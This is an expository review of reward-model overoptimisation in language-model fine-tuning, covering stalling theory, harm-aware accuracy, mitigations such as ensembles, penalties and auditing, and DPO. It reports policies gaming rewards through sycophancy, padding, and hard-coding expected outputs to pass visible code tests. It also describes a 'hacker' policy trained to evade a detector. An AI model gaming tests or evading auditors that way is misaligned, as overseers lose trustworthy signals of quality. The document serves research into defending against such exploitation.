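An error in an answer's score makes little difference if the score is below average. When training follows the exact gradient, the average only rises, so the answer's logit falls from the start and keeps falling, whether the answer should have scored −0.9 or −0.4. The exception is when the reward model underrates the best answer, because the policy may then never learn to give it.

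A wrong score for a very rare answer matters little because the answer's low probability makes its updates tiny. This holds even when the gradient includes every possible answer, so it doesn't depend on sampling missing the rare ones. But the probability below which this is guaranteed shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The theory also assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover the huge errors that cause the heavy-tailed failures of the KL penalty.

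The first row of the table describes ordinary reward hacking. The second and last rows depend on stalling, the most surprising part of the theory.

### Stalling on a mediocre answer

Shang and colleagues illustrate stalling with five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. In one version, the policy starts by giving the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50%, and each bad one 15%. Its average reward is

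0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.

When training uses the true rewards, the best answer's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the mediocre answer's rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. The best answer therefore loses probability, even though it has the highest reward. After about 250 steps at the experiment's learning rate of 0.1, the policy gives the mediocre answer 97% of the time and the best answer less than 1%.

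By then, learning has almost stopped. The policy's average reward is about 0.76, so the mediocre answer scores barely above average. The best answer scores further above average, but the policy gives it so rarely that its logit hardly moves.

If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average proxy reward starts at −0.9, and only the best answer scores above it. The best answer's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9, or 0.095, while the others all fall. After 250 steps, the policy gives the best answer about 97% of the time, because the wrong score kept it from getting stuck on the mediocre one.

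The benefit of the wrong score takes time to appear. For the first 100 steps, training with the true rewards produces better answers on average, because the model improves quickly by moving from bad answers to a mediocre one.

This example also shows a weakness of choosing a reward model by its reward variance at the start of training. The starting variance is 0.82 with the true rewards and 0.19 with the wrong score, so this method would select the true rewards, which lead to the stall. As the policy settles on the mediocre answer, the variance under the true rewards falls to about 0.07. Shang and colleagues make the same point about their theorem. Low variance still explains why learning stops, but it develops during training.

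They proved that the delay caused by the mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof holds only under narrow conditions. For instance, with a mediocre reward of 0.8, the bad answers together must start with between 4% and 8% of the probability. But the policy also stalled in the five-answer experiment, where the bad answers started with much more than that, so the effect isn't limited to cases the proof covers. They also got similar results when the policy learned from sampled answers instead of the exact gradient.

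Whether a mediocre answer stalls training can depend on how similar it is to the best answer. Suppose the mediocre answer is a correct but incomplete explanation and the best answer is the complete one. Rewarding the first may also make the second more likely, because the network represents them in similar ways. In the theory, the mediocre answer then needn't cause a stall, and giving it a decent score may even be necessary to reach the best answer. If the network represents the two answers in opposing ways, the stall gets worse. Lowering the score of every mediocre answer would therefore be a bad general rule.

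### Partial credit in language models

The clearest evidence of stalling in real language models comes from a test with verifiable rewards. Shang and colleagues added the same two formatting constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, to 4,000 prompts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO with each of two rewards. One gave 0.5 for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

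If the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy one. Here, the mediocre answer was one that met only one constraint. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints could teach the policy to meet both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, either reward tended to work well. Results were similar for a Llama model and an OLMo model.

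Withholding partial credit was also risky. In the main example, the policy learned both constraints in only about half the runs with the all-or-nothing reward and neither in the rest, because it rarely produced a fully correct answer to learn from. For some other pairs of constraints, the policy learned both with partial credit but not with the all-or-nothing reward. The theory identifies a real danger, but the starting probabilities alone don't reliably predict which reward will work.

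### Harm-aware accuracy

If some errors are harmless, a test of reward models shouldn't penalise them. Shang and colleagues therefore proposed harm-aware accuracy, which counts a test example as correct if ordinary accuracy does or if every worse answer scores below the policy's average on that prompt.

For example, suppose the better answer scores −0.5, the worse answer scores −0.2 and the policy's average is 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would make the worse answer less likely anyway. The average has to come from the policy being trained, so the same reward model can have different harm-aware accuracy for different policies. The team estimated the average from 10 answers per prompt, which takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning.

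In the team's experiment with 13 reward models and four policies, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, though still weakly. The next table, calculated from the published results, shows how much of the gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy, as a percentage of the gain from the best reward model for each policy.

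| Policy | Choosing by ordinary accuracy | Choosing by harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 3% | 3% |

The reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy was the best one for both Llama policies, but the metric did slightly worse for OLMo. For Qwen, harm-aware accuracy was almost identical to ordinary accuracy for every reward model. Qwen had no instruction tuning, so its average scores were probably low, and few of the worse answers in the test data scored below them.

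Neither measure predicted the most serious failure. InternLM2 1.8B, a small public reward model, ranked 82.8% of the test pairs correctly, the sixth-highest accuracy of the 13. Its harm-aware accuracy for the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy was 85.0%, close to the middle of the range. But training with it reduced that policy's ground-truth reward by 1.95, while the other 12 reward models raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. A GPT model that compared the policy's answers before and after training chose the new ones less than 1% of the time. The same reward model improved the 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, whose new answers won 70% of comparisons, and produced the largest gain of any reward model for OLMo.

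The cause of that collapse is unclear, but the collapse is strong evidence that a reward model can suit one policy and ruin another, even within the same family. It also shows an important limit of harm-aware accuracy, which can excuse harmless errors but doesn't measure how easily a policy can find and exploit harmful ones. Shang and colleagues suggest two other limits: rankings contain only coarse information about quality, and test sets often lack the prompts and answers that matter in training. Both kinds of accuracy were much less useful when the team measured them on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

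### How far the theories apply

The proofs by Razin and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues simplify training considerably. Both assume tiny steps along the exact gradient, while real training estimates the gradient from a few answers per prompt. Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time covers ordinary language models that write one token at a time, but their other two theorems cover only policies with a separate logit for each answer, where learning about one answer can't help with another. Shang and colleagues' theory allows answers to share features but covers only a single prompt.

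The effect of low reward variance also depends on the optimiser. Both teams trained their language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. If reward variance were low on every prompt, Adam would enlarge the small updates and undo much of the slowdown the theorem predicts. In practice, low variance probably hurts mainly because the useful signal is small compared with noise, or because a few high-variance prompts dominate the updates. Razin and colleagues sampled only two answers per prompt, which makes the gradient estimate especially noisy. Sampling more answers might reduce the disadvantage of a low-variance reward model.

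The experiments confirm the general direction of both theories in real neural networks, but the policies had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the main tests used reward models as the ground truth. Shang and colleagues also reported win rates from a GPT judge, which makes their findings less dependent on one definition of quality, but neither team measured human preferences. There is strong support for the claim that accuracy alone is not enough, but much weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

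Reward variance is still worth checking because measuring it requires no labels. Razin and colleagues measured it with 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, which takes a small fraction of the work of a training run. A very low value is a reason to reject a reward model or sample more answers per prompt. A high value is a good sign only if the reward model also ranks the policy's own answers well, and checking that requires labels. Even then, a short training run is worthwhile, because InternLM2 would have passed an accuracy check.

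## Which methods reduce exploitation, and what do they cost?

No known method stops a policy from exploiting its reward model, but several delay or reduce the damage. A developer can improve the comparisons, change the reward model, constrain the policy update, or detect exploitation and withhold the reward. The extra computation ranges from almost none to about three times that of ordinary RLHF. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that used other models to evaluate the trained policies, so the benefit to human readers is uncertain.

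### Better comparisons

The most direct remedy is to pause training, have people compare the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and resume, as Meta did for *Llama 2*. If the policy has started padding its answers, labellers can see the padding and mark it down. In the Pythia experiment by Razin and colleagues, comparisons of the policy's own answers made the reward model about 7 percentage points more accurate on such answers. A model supplied the labels in that experiment, but human labels can mean paying for another vendor contract every round.

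New labels correct only the faults that labellers notice. Wang and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced the labellers with an automated search for answers that the reward model overrates:

1. Train two reward models on the same comparisons in different orders.
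2. Train an adversarial policy to write answers that the first model scores above average and the second scores very low.
3. Keep the answers on which the two models disagree far more than usual.
4. Pair each one with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary answer as better, and add about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data.
5. Train a new reward model from scratch and repeat. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

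The search also worked on three leading public reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed 79% to 100% of the sampled errors, depending on the reward model.

Policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF. Their best quality rose only slightly in the simulated tests, so the method mainly gives the developer more room for error in choosing how long to train. The method took 672 processor-hours instead of 224. At $3 per processor-hour, the extra time would cost about $1,300, far less than a new labelling contract. But the search misses any answer that both reward models overrate, and adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the trained policy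 worse.

Another approach is to write examples that separate real quality from the features that usually accompany it. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the qualities that matter for each prompt, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrote answers to improve or worsen one quality while changing as little else as possible. The better version in each pair counts as the preferred answer.

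One method trains the reward model to ignore misleading features without anyone having to list them in advance. It adds training examples in which a pair of answers is attached to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so the pair is labelled a tie, even if one answer is longer or better formatted. The loss for a tie is the average of the Bradley-Terry losses for a preference for each answer. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by one point and 1.13 when they differ by two.

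These examples raised the accuracy of a conventional reward model with 9 billion parameters from 79.1% to 85.5% on RewardBench. A simpler method, which adds comparisons with answers taken at random from other prompts, reached 83.5% and did better on the difficult chat questions. When each reward model chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred the new model's choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary model's 21.9%, and the rest were ties. Leaving out ties, the new model won about two thirds of comparisons for every number of answers from 4 to 32, so its advantage stayed about the same as selection got stronger. Even 32 answers correspond to only 2.5 nats, so these results are weak evidence about a long reinforcement learning run. The method needs no new human labels, but it needs many calls to a language model, and the reward model learns that model's standard of quality.

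### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score every answer. The members usually share their training data and differ only in random choices, such as the order of the data. If one overrates an answer by accident, the others probably won't. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and

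mean − λ × variance,

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. The table applies these rules to invented scores from three members, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Fools one member | 0.3 | 3.0, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| Fools every member | 0.4 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

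Averaging the ensemble's scores ranks the answer that one member overrates above the sound answer. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance ranks these two correctly, but all three methods give their highest score to the answer that every member overrates.

Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't reveal an error they all share, because that error cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Suppose each score is the true quality plus a shared error with a variance of 0.5 and an individual error with a variance of 1. Averaging five members cuts the total error variance from 1.5 to 0.7, but no number of members can bring it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies, showing that an ensemble whose members share a bias leads to the policy that suits the biased average reward.

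Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five small reward models in simulation, with a larger reward model as the ground truth. They reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human inconsistency. Under best-of-n sampling, the ensembles' final true reward was about 75% higher than the average for single reward models, or about 30% higher when the labels were clean. True reward didn't decline, even with 12,500 samples, when the ensemble used its lowest score or penalized variance among its scores. With PPO, these two rules also needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the true reward.

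Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained ensembles on real human preferences and found less benefit. To make the members more diverse, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and built a reward model on each. They also had to add a small term to the training loss to give all members' scores the same zero point, because otherwise the minimum score across members would be meaningless.

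On a Reddit summarization task, the summaries this ensemble selected in best-of-n sampling beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained network and 85.3% for a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, ensembles made drops in quality less common but didn't eliminate them.

Some forms of exploitation persisted with every ensemble. A policy trained to be helpful came to write lists in about half its answers, compared with only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the policy can move to answers far from the training data, where all the reward models in the ensemble are wrong in the same direction, so low disagreement among them does not indicate accuracy.

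Later tests by other teams had mixed results. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and true quality for ordinary answers, but a strong one (−0.70) for answers written to fool a reward model. A disagreement penalty may therefore add noise until the policy starts writing strange answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared one reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones. The ensemble produced a worse policy in four of six settings. In the worst case, 6.1% of the policy's summaries beat the human-written references, down from 15.7% before training.

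An ensemble of five reward models needs five times the memory and computing of one. If each has 72 billion parameters, the weights alone fill 720 GB. Coste and colleagues found little difference between ensembles of four and five. Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results by pretraining each member separately, but that is far too expensive for most developers of large models.

### Cheaper changes to the reward model

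Weight averaging keeps some of an ensemble's benefit but requires running only one model. The developer fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained network, then averages each parameter across them to make one network. This tends to shrink errors peculiar to one training run. But the averaged network gives only one score, so the developer can't penalise disagreement between models. Eisenstein and colleagues, who had found reward models with the same pretraining to be less diverse, note that researchers had applied weight averaging only to such models.

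*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses an ensemble of reward models that share one large network but have separate final layers, and takes the minimum of their scores. This saves most of the memory that separate models would need, but the models probably have many errors in common because they share nearly all their parameters.

Developers can also estimate uncertainty from a single reward model's internal features, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes. When Ono and colleagues tested this method on summaries, it raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 21.0% under ordinary training to 47.0%, but it lowered the rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy of another family from 66.9% to 58.1%. It also made each step roughly 50% slower and required the reward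 model's original training data, which a developer using a public reward model may not have.

If a policy exploits the reward model mainly by writing longer answers, a developer can target length directly. ODIN, a method from 2024, puts two output layers on one reward model. Training pushes one to follow answer length and keeps the other independent of it, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ODIN on a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary PPO lengthened the average answer from 142 tokens to 341, while PPO with ODIN lengthened it to 192. The two policies' answers matched reference summaries about equally well. The second output layer adds almost no computation, but ODIN is designed to correct only for length.

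### Restraining the policy update

Early stopping needs no change to the algorithm. The developer saves the policy at intervals, compares the saved versions on true quality and keeps the best. This saves computing but requires repeated evaluation, and it gives up any later improvement a better method could have achieved. In one simulated run by Ono and colleagues, true reward under ordinary training peaked at about 100 nats. Stopping there would have prevented the later decline, but their own method still ended with a higher true reward than that peak.

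A KL penalty is almost as simple, but Gao and colleagues found that it did no better than early stopping. It can also limit useful improvement. In tests by Beigi and colleagues, it cut the 8-billion-parameter policy's rate of sycophantic answers from 67.6% to 53.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 79.2 to 70.1.

KL divergence can also miss rare, extreme behaviour, which is why the penalty can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed. *Correlated Proxies* uses chi-squared divergence (χ²) instead. Both measures use the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. χ² divergence is the average of this ratio over the trained policy's answers, minus 1. KL divergence averages the ratio's natural logarithm over the same answers, so a ratio of 10,000 counts as only 9.2.

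Which of two policies looks safer can depend on whether we measure KL divergence or χ². Suppose the starting policy gave a particular answer once in a million times, and one policy now gives it 1% of the time. That policy's KL divergence is 0.08 nats, but its χ² is about 100. Another policy that writes only the higher-scoring half of the starting policy's answers has a larger KL divergence, 0.69 nats, but a χ² of only 1.

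The paper proves a lower limit on the gain in true reward. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

where r is the correlation between the two rewards on the starting policy's answers. Take r = 0.8 and normally distributed scores. The policy that keeps the better half raises the proxy reward by 0.8 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of about 0.25. For the policy with the rare answer, the theorem guarantees nothing until the proxy gain exceeds 6.

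The method maximises the proxy reward minus a χ² penalty. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, the penalty's strength is the standard deviation of the proxy reward multiplied by √(1 − r²). A developer therefore needs some measurements of true quality to estimate r. The penalty also discourages excellent answers that the starting policy almost never wrote.

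Ono and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how much the policy learns from each answer. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average for the group of answers to the same prompt, and a wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The method gives less weight to signs that a small change in the reward model would reverse:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
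2. For each answer, the algorithm measures the distance between its internal features in the reward model and the group's average features.
3. It divides the size of the advantage by this distance. The result, called the radius, is the smallest change in the reward model's last layer that would reverse the sign.
4. It sets a threshold so that a chosen share of the batch, such as 40%, has a smaller radius.
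5. It multiplies each advantage by 1 − threshold/radius and updates the policy as usual.

Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1. The first is 2 units from the average features, so its radius is 0.3 and its advantage shrinks to 0.4. The second is 10 units away, so its radius is 0.06 and its advantage becomes −0.4. Training makes the second answer less likely because its score was not far enough above average, given how unusual its features are.

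In the simulation with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the win rate on summaries from 15.7% to 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training. The benefit was smaller or absent elsewhere. With one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the method reached 66.0%, slightly below the 66.9% from ordinary training, while an existing method that modifies reward-model training reached 78.3%. The gains were largest when the reward model had little training data.

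The extra calculation added no measurable time per step. But the team chose every method's settings by win rate under the simulated ground truth, which a developer doesn't have. The true reward still collapsed with a very weak KL penalty, so the method doesn't replace that penalty.

### Detecting exploitation

Beigi and colleagues' method, adversarial reward auditing, trains a detector to recognise exploitation while the policy is learning. It has two stages. In the first, a "hacker" policy learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without being detected by an "auditor", a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations as input. The auditor is trained on answers that people preferred and on suspicious hacker answers, which outscore the preferred answer but differ from the rejected one in an unusual way. Training alternates between the hacker and the auditor.

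In the second stage, the developer freezes the auditor and trains a new policy on

reward × (auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ,

where γ sets how severely the method punishes suspicion. In one test, the auditor gave genuine high-scoring answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploitative ones 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer with the first probability keeps 79% of its reward and one with the second keeps 4%. The rewards have to be positive, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number raises it.

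The next table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Cheating means passing visible programming tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected outputs. The last column shows the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
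| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| Ensemble (mean) | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial reward-model training | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Auditing nearly eliminated the increase in sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. All the older methods retested in the table also reduced exploitation. ODIN's result on sycophancy is odd because the method is meant to remove only the effect of length. Helpfulness fell by 12 points with ODIN, so it may have weakened training as a whole. The team that invented auditing also chose the settings for the competing methods, so the size of auditing's lead needs independent confirmation.

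Auditing requires a fixed reward model whose activations the developer can read. A team that updates its reward model with new comparisons would probably have to retrain the auditor each time. The first stage also adds a full reinforcement learning run and several settings to tune. Detectors trained on sycophancy worked fairly well on excessive length and vice versa, but detectors transferred poorly to or from code. Beigi and colleagues warn that the method may miss exploits that resemble real preferences or come from faults in the preference data.

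The hacker experiments also provide evidence that exploitation can spread to other behavior. A hacker trained only to cheat on code gave sycophantic answers 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although its training did not reward sycophancy. This evidence is more direct than the goblin case, but it comes from a policy trained specifically to find exploits and avoid detection.

Much the same team developed a way to examine a policy after training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from behaviour. Because the ideal policy under a KL penalty shifts probability according to reward, the change in an answer's probability reveals its reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The method has four steps:

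1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the model before and after RLHF.
2. Train a network to pick the one answer from the trained model out of a set in which the other four come from the starting model. The network's score serves as the reconstructed reward.
3. Use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits internal activations into separate features, to break this reward into parts that people can interpret.
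4. Find the features that contribute unusually strongly to the reward on known examples of exploitation. Then fine-tune the policy again with those features removed or penalised.

The reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the actual rewards. In three tests, the flagged features ranked a random exploitative answer above a random normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward. Penalising those features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while correct refusals of harmful requests rose slightly.

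The method doesn't need the original reward model, which makes it useful for auditing another team's finished policy. It does need the model from before RLHF and about 100 to 500 labelled examples of exploitation, so someone must already know what the exploitation looks like. The developer has also already paid for the flawed training run, and most versions of the repair require another.

### Cost and evidence compared

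The table compares the methods by what they add to ordinary RLHF and by who or what judged the results.

| Method | Extra labels | Extra computing | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh comparisons | A new batch each round | Retraining the reward model | Reward model |
| Adversarial training | None | About 3 times ordinary RLHF in total | Language models, reward models |
| Causal rubrics | None | Rewriting answers once | GPT-4, benchmarks (best-of-n) |
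| Ensemble of five | None | 5 times the reward-model cost | Reward models, a language model |
| Length separation | None | Almost none | GPT-4o, reference summaries |
| Early stopping | Quality checks during training | None, and may save some | Simulated ground truth |
| KL penalty | None | Memory for the starting policy | Reward models, GPT-4o |
| χ² penalty | Enough to estimate r | Similar to a KL penalty | Mathematical proof |
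| Sign robustness | None, apart from tuning | Almost none | Simulated ground truth |
| Auditing | Checked examples of good answers | Another reinforcement learning run | GPT models, task scores |
| *IR³* | 100–500 exploitative answers | Analysis and further fine-tuning | Reward models, GPT-4 |

People did not judge the finished policies in any of these experiments. Human annotators checked only the overrated answers that Bukharin and colleagues found. A model used as a judge can miss the decline that a method is supposed to prevent. In *AlpacaFarm*, for example, the decline disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the crowdworkers. The hidden programming tests are less prone to this problem, but they cover only code.

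Ensembles have had the most independent testing, but the results are too inconsistent to justify using five large reward models by default. A modest KL penalty with early stopping is a sensible first choice, since both add little to the cost of training and are easy to combine with other methods. Adversarial training is worth trying next if the reward model has faults that a second one can detect. Whichever method they choose, developers should spend part of the budget on having people compare saved versions of the policy, because hidden tests and reference answers exist for only some tasks and a judging model can miss a decline in quality.

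## Can fine-tuning do without a separately trained reward model?

Developers can fine-tune a language model without training a separate reward model, and many now do. They can train directly on preference comparisons, check answers with a program, or use a general-purpose language model to judge them. Each substitute removes some of the cost, but in experiments with each one, policies still learned to score well without doing what the developer wanted. A separate reward model is hardest to replace in open-ended chat, where no program can check an answer.

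### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, needs neither a reward model nor new answers from the policy during training. It starts from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and then rescales. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log(trained probability / starting probability) + β × log Z,

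where Z is the sum used for rescaling. Nobody can compute Z, because it covers every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between two rewards, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. DPO therefore puts

gap = β × log(ratio for the better answer) − β × log(ratio for the worse answer)

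into the ordinary reward-model loss, where each ratio is the trained probability divided by the starting one. Lowering the loss changes the policy itself, which now doubles as a reward model. Its implicit score for an answer is β times the logarithm of that answer's ratio.

Suppose β is 0.1. To predict a 73% chance that a judge prefers the better answer, the policy needs a reward gap of 1 between the two answers. Training then has to increase the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's by a factor of about 22,000. Spread over a 500-token answer, that is about 2% per token.

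How much hardware DPO saves depends on the size of the reward model it replaces. DPO needs only the policy and a frozen copy of the starting policy, which take 126 GB of memory and 56 trillion operations per answer in the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter policy. That is less than half the memory and about a quarter of the operations of RLOO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, but the saving is much smaller if the reward model has only 7 billion parameters. DPO also avoids generating answers token by token, which is slow. The developer still has to buy the comparisons, which are the largest expense.

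### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality rises and then falls under DPO much as it does under ordinary RLHF. They trained Pythia policies with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each method. They used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

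With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. When β allowed a lot of movement, the best policy came about a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted the win rates well, but so did one with the same form as the best-of-n formula. The win rate fell less for larger policies, and it fell little or not at all for the 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with IPO.

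People had labelled the comparisons, and the decline appeared even in GPT-4's evaluations. This fits what *AlpacaFarm* suggests, that noisy human labels make the decline worse.

Part of the explanation is that the DPO loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the starting policy gives A and B equal probability. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares C with anything. The loss is lowest when A and B remain equally probable. A policy that gives each 50% reaches that minimum, but so does one that gives each 0.5% and C 99%. Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar shift in a small artificial task with a single comparison, where both compared answers became less probable and sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

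An ordinary reward model may also score C inaccurately. But ordinary RLHF applies its KL penalty to the answers the policy writes, so a policy that began writing C almost every time would be penalized. DPO derives its loss from the same penalty, but a finite set of comparisons can't enforce it on answers that nobody compared.

Length was a problem here too, and adding a length correction to DPO changed the curve but did not remove the decline. Among policies of the same size, the implicit score's ranking accuracy had no clear relationship with the quality of their summaries.

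### Why fresh answers bring the reward model back

The implicit reward model inside a DPO policy is often less accurate on unfamiliar wording than an ordinary reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same comparisons. The ordinary reward models were generally more accurate on paraphrased or translated test answers. The implicit ones did about as well or better on mathematics and code, which were outside the training data.

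The difference comes from how each kind calculates its score. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal summary of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for two paraphrases. The implicit score adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. Making "the trial failed" more probable may not make "the study was unsuccessful" more probable, and can even make it less so.

Having to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them does not seem to explain why the implicit model does worse. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are much easier to check than to find. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary reward model, but never produced a correct route.

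Developers can improve DPO by having the policy write new answers during training, but then something has to judge those answers. One common version, iterative DPO, first trains an explicit preference model to do this. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently beat DPO trained on fixed data, and explicit preference models classified newly generated answers more accurately than DPO's implicit one.

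*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) measured the value of fresh answers on a larger policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained with DPO and with GRPO. Athene, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored the chat answers, and a program compared the final mathematics answers with a reference. The table shows accuracy on a mathematics test after mathematics training, and scores on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as judge, after chat training.

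| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO on answers from the starting policy | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, answers from a copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, answers from the current policy | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Generating new answers during training mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. All the chat runs used the Athene reward model, including the run on fixed answers, so the table doesn't measure what a developer loses by having no reward model. Training DPO on fixed answers reduces the compute it needs but loses much of its advantage in quality. Updating the copy of the model that writes answers only every 10 steps kept most of the benefit and lets many processors generate answers in parallel.

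Bringing back the reward model also brought back exploitation. Athene gave longer answers higher scores, so answers in the chat runs grew longer, and the team had to correct for length when choosing which saved version of each policy to keep.

Fixed data isn't always worse. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, it did about as well as PPO with the best reward models.

### Rewards that a program can compute

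A program that compares a final answer with a reference answer runs in a fraction of a second and uses no GPU memory. For code, the program runs unit tests instead. The developer doesn't have to pay for preference comparisons or a reward model, since they can check any number of attempts against one reference answer.

Training without a separate reward model still requires a set of problems and the policy's answers to them. Lanchantin and colleagues had to discard three kinds of problem from a public mathematics collection: proofs, which can't be checked by matching a final answer; multiple-choice questions, which encourage guessing; and synthetic problems, which may have had wrong reference answers. That left 261,440 problems. For about half the prompts in each training batch, the policy's answers were either all right or all wrong, so the policy learned nothing from those prompts.

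Whether generating all these answers is worthwhile depends partly on how strong the policy already is. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods on school mathematics. With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, reinforcement learning used 46 times as much computation as the best methods that used fixed data and was slightly less accurate. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, reinforcement learning reached 58.0% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for imitating worked solutions and 49.8% for DPO. The paper attributes this improvement to the larger policy writing enough correct solutions to learn from.

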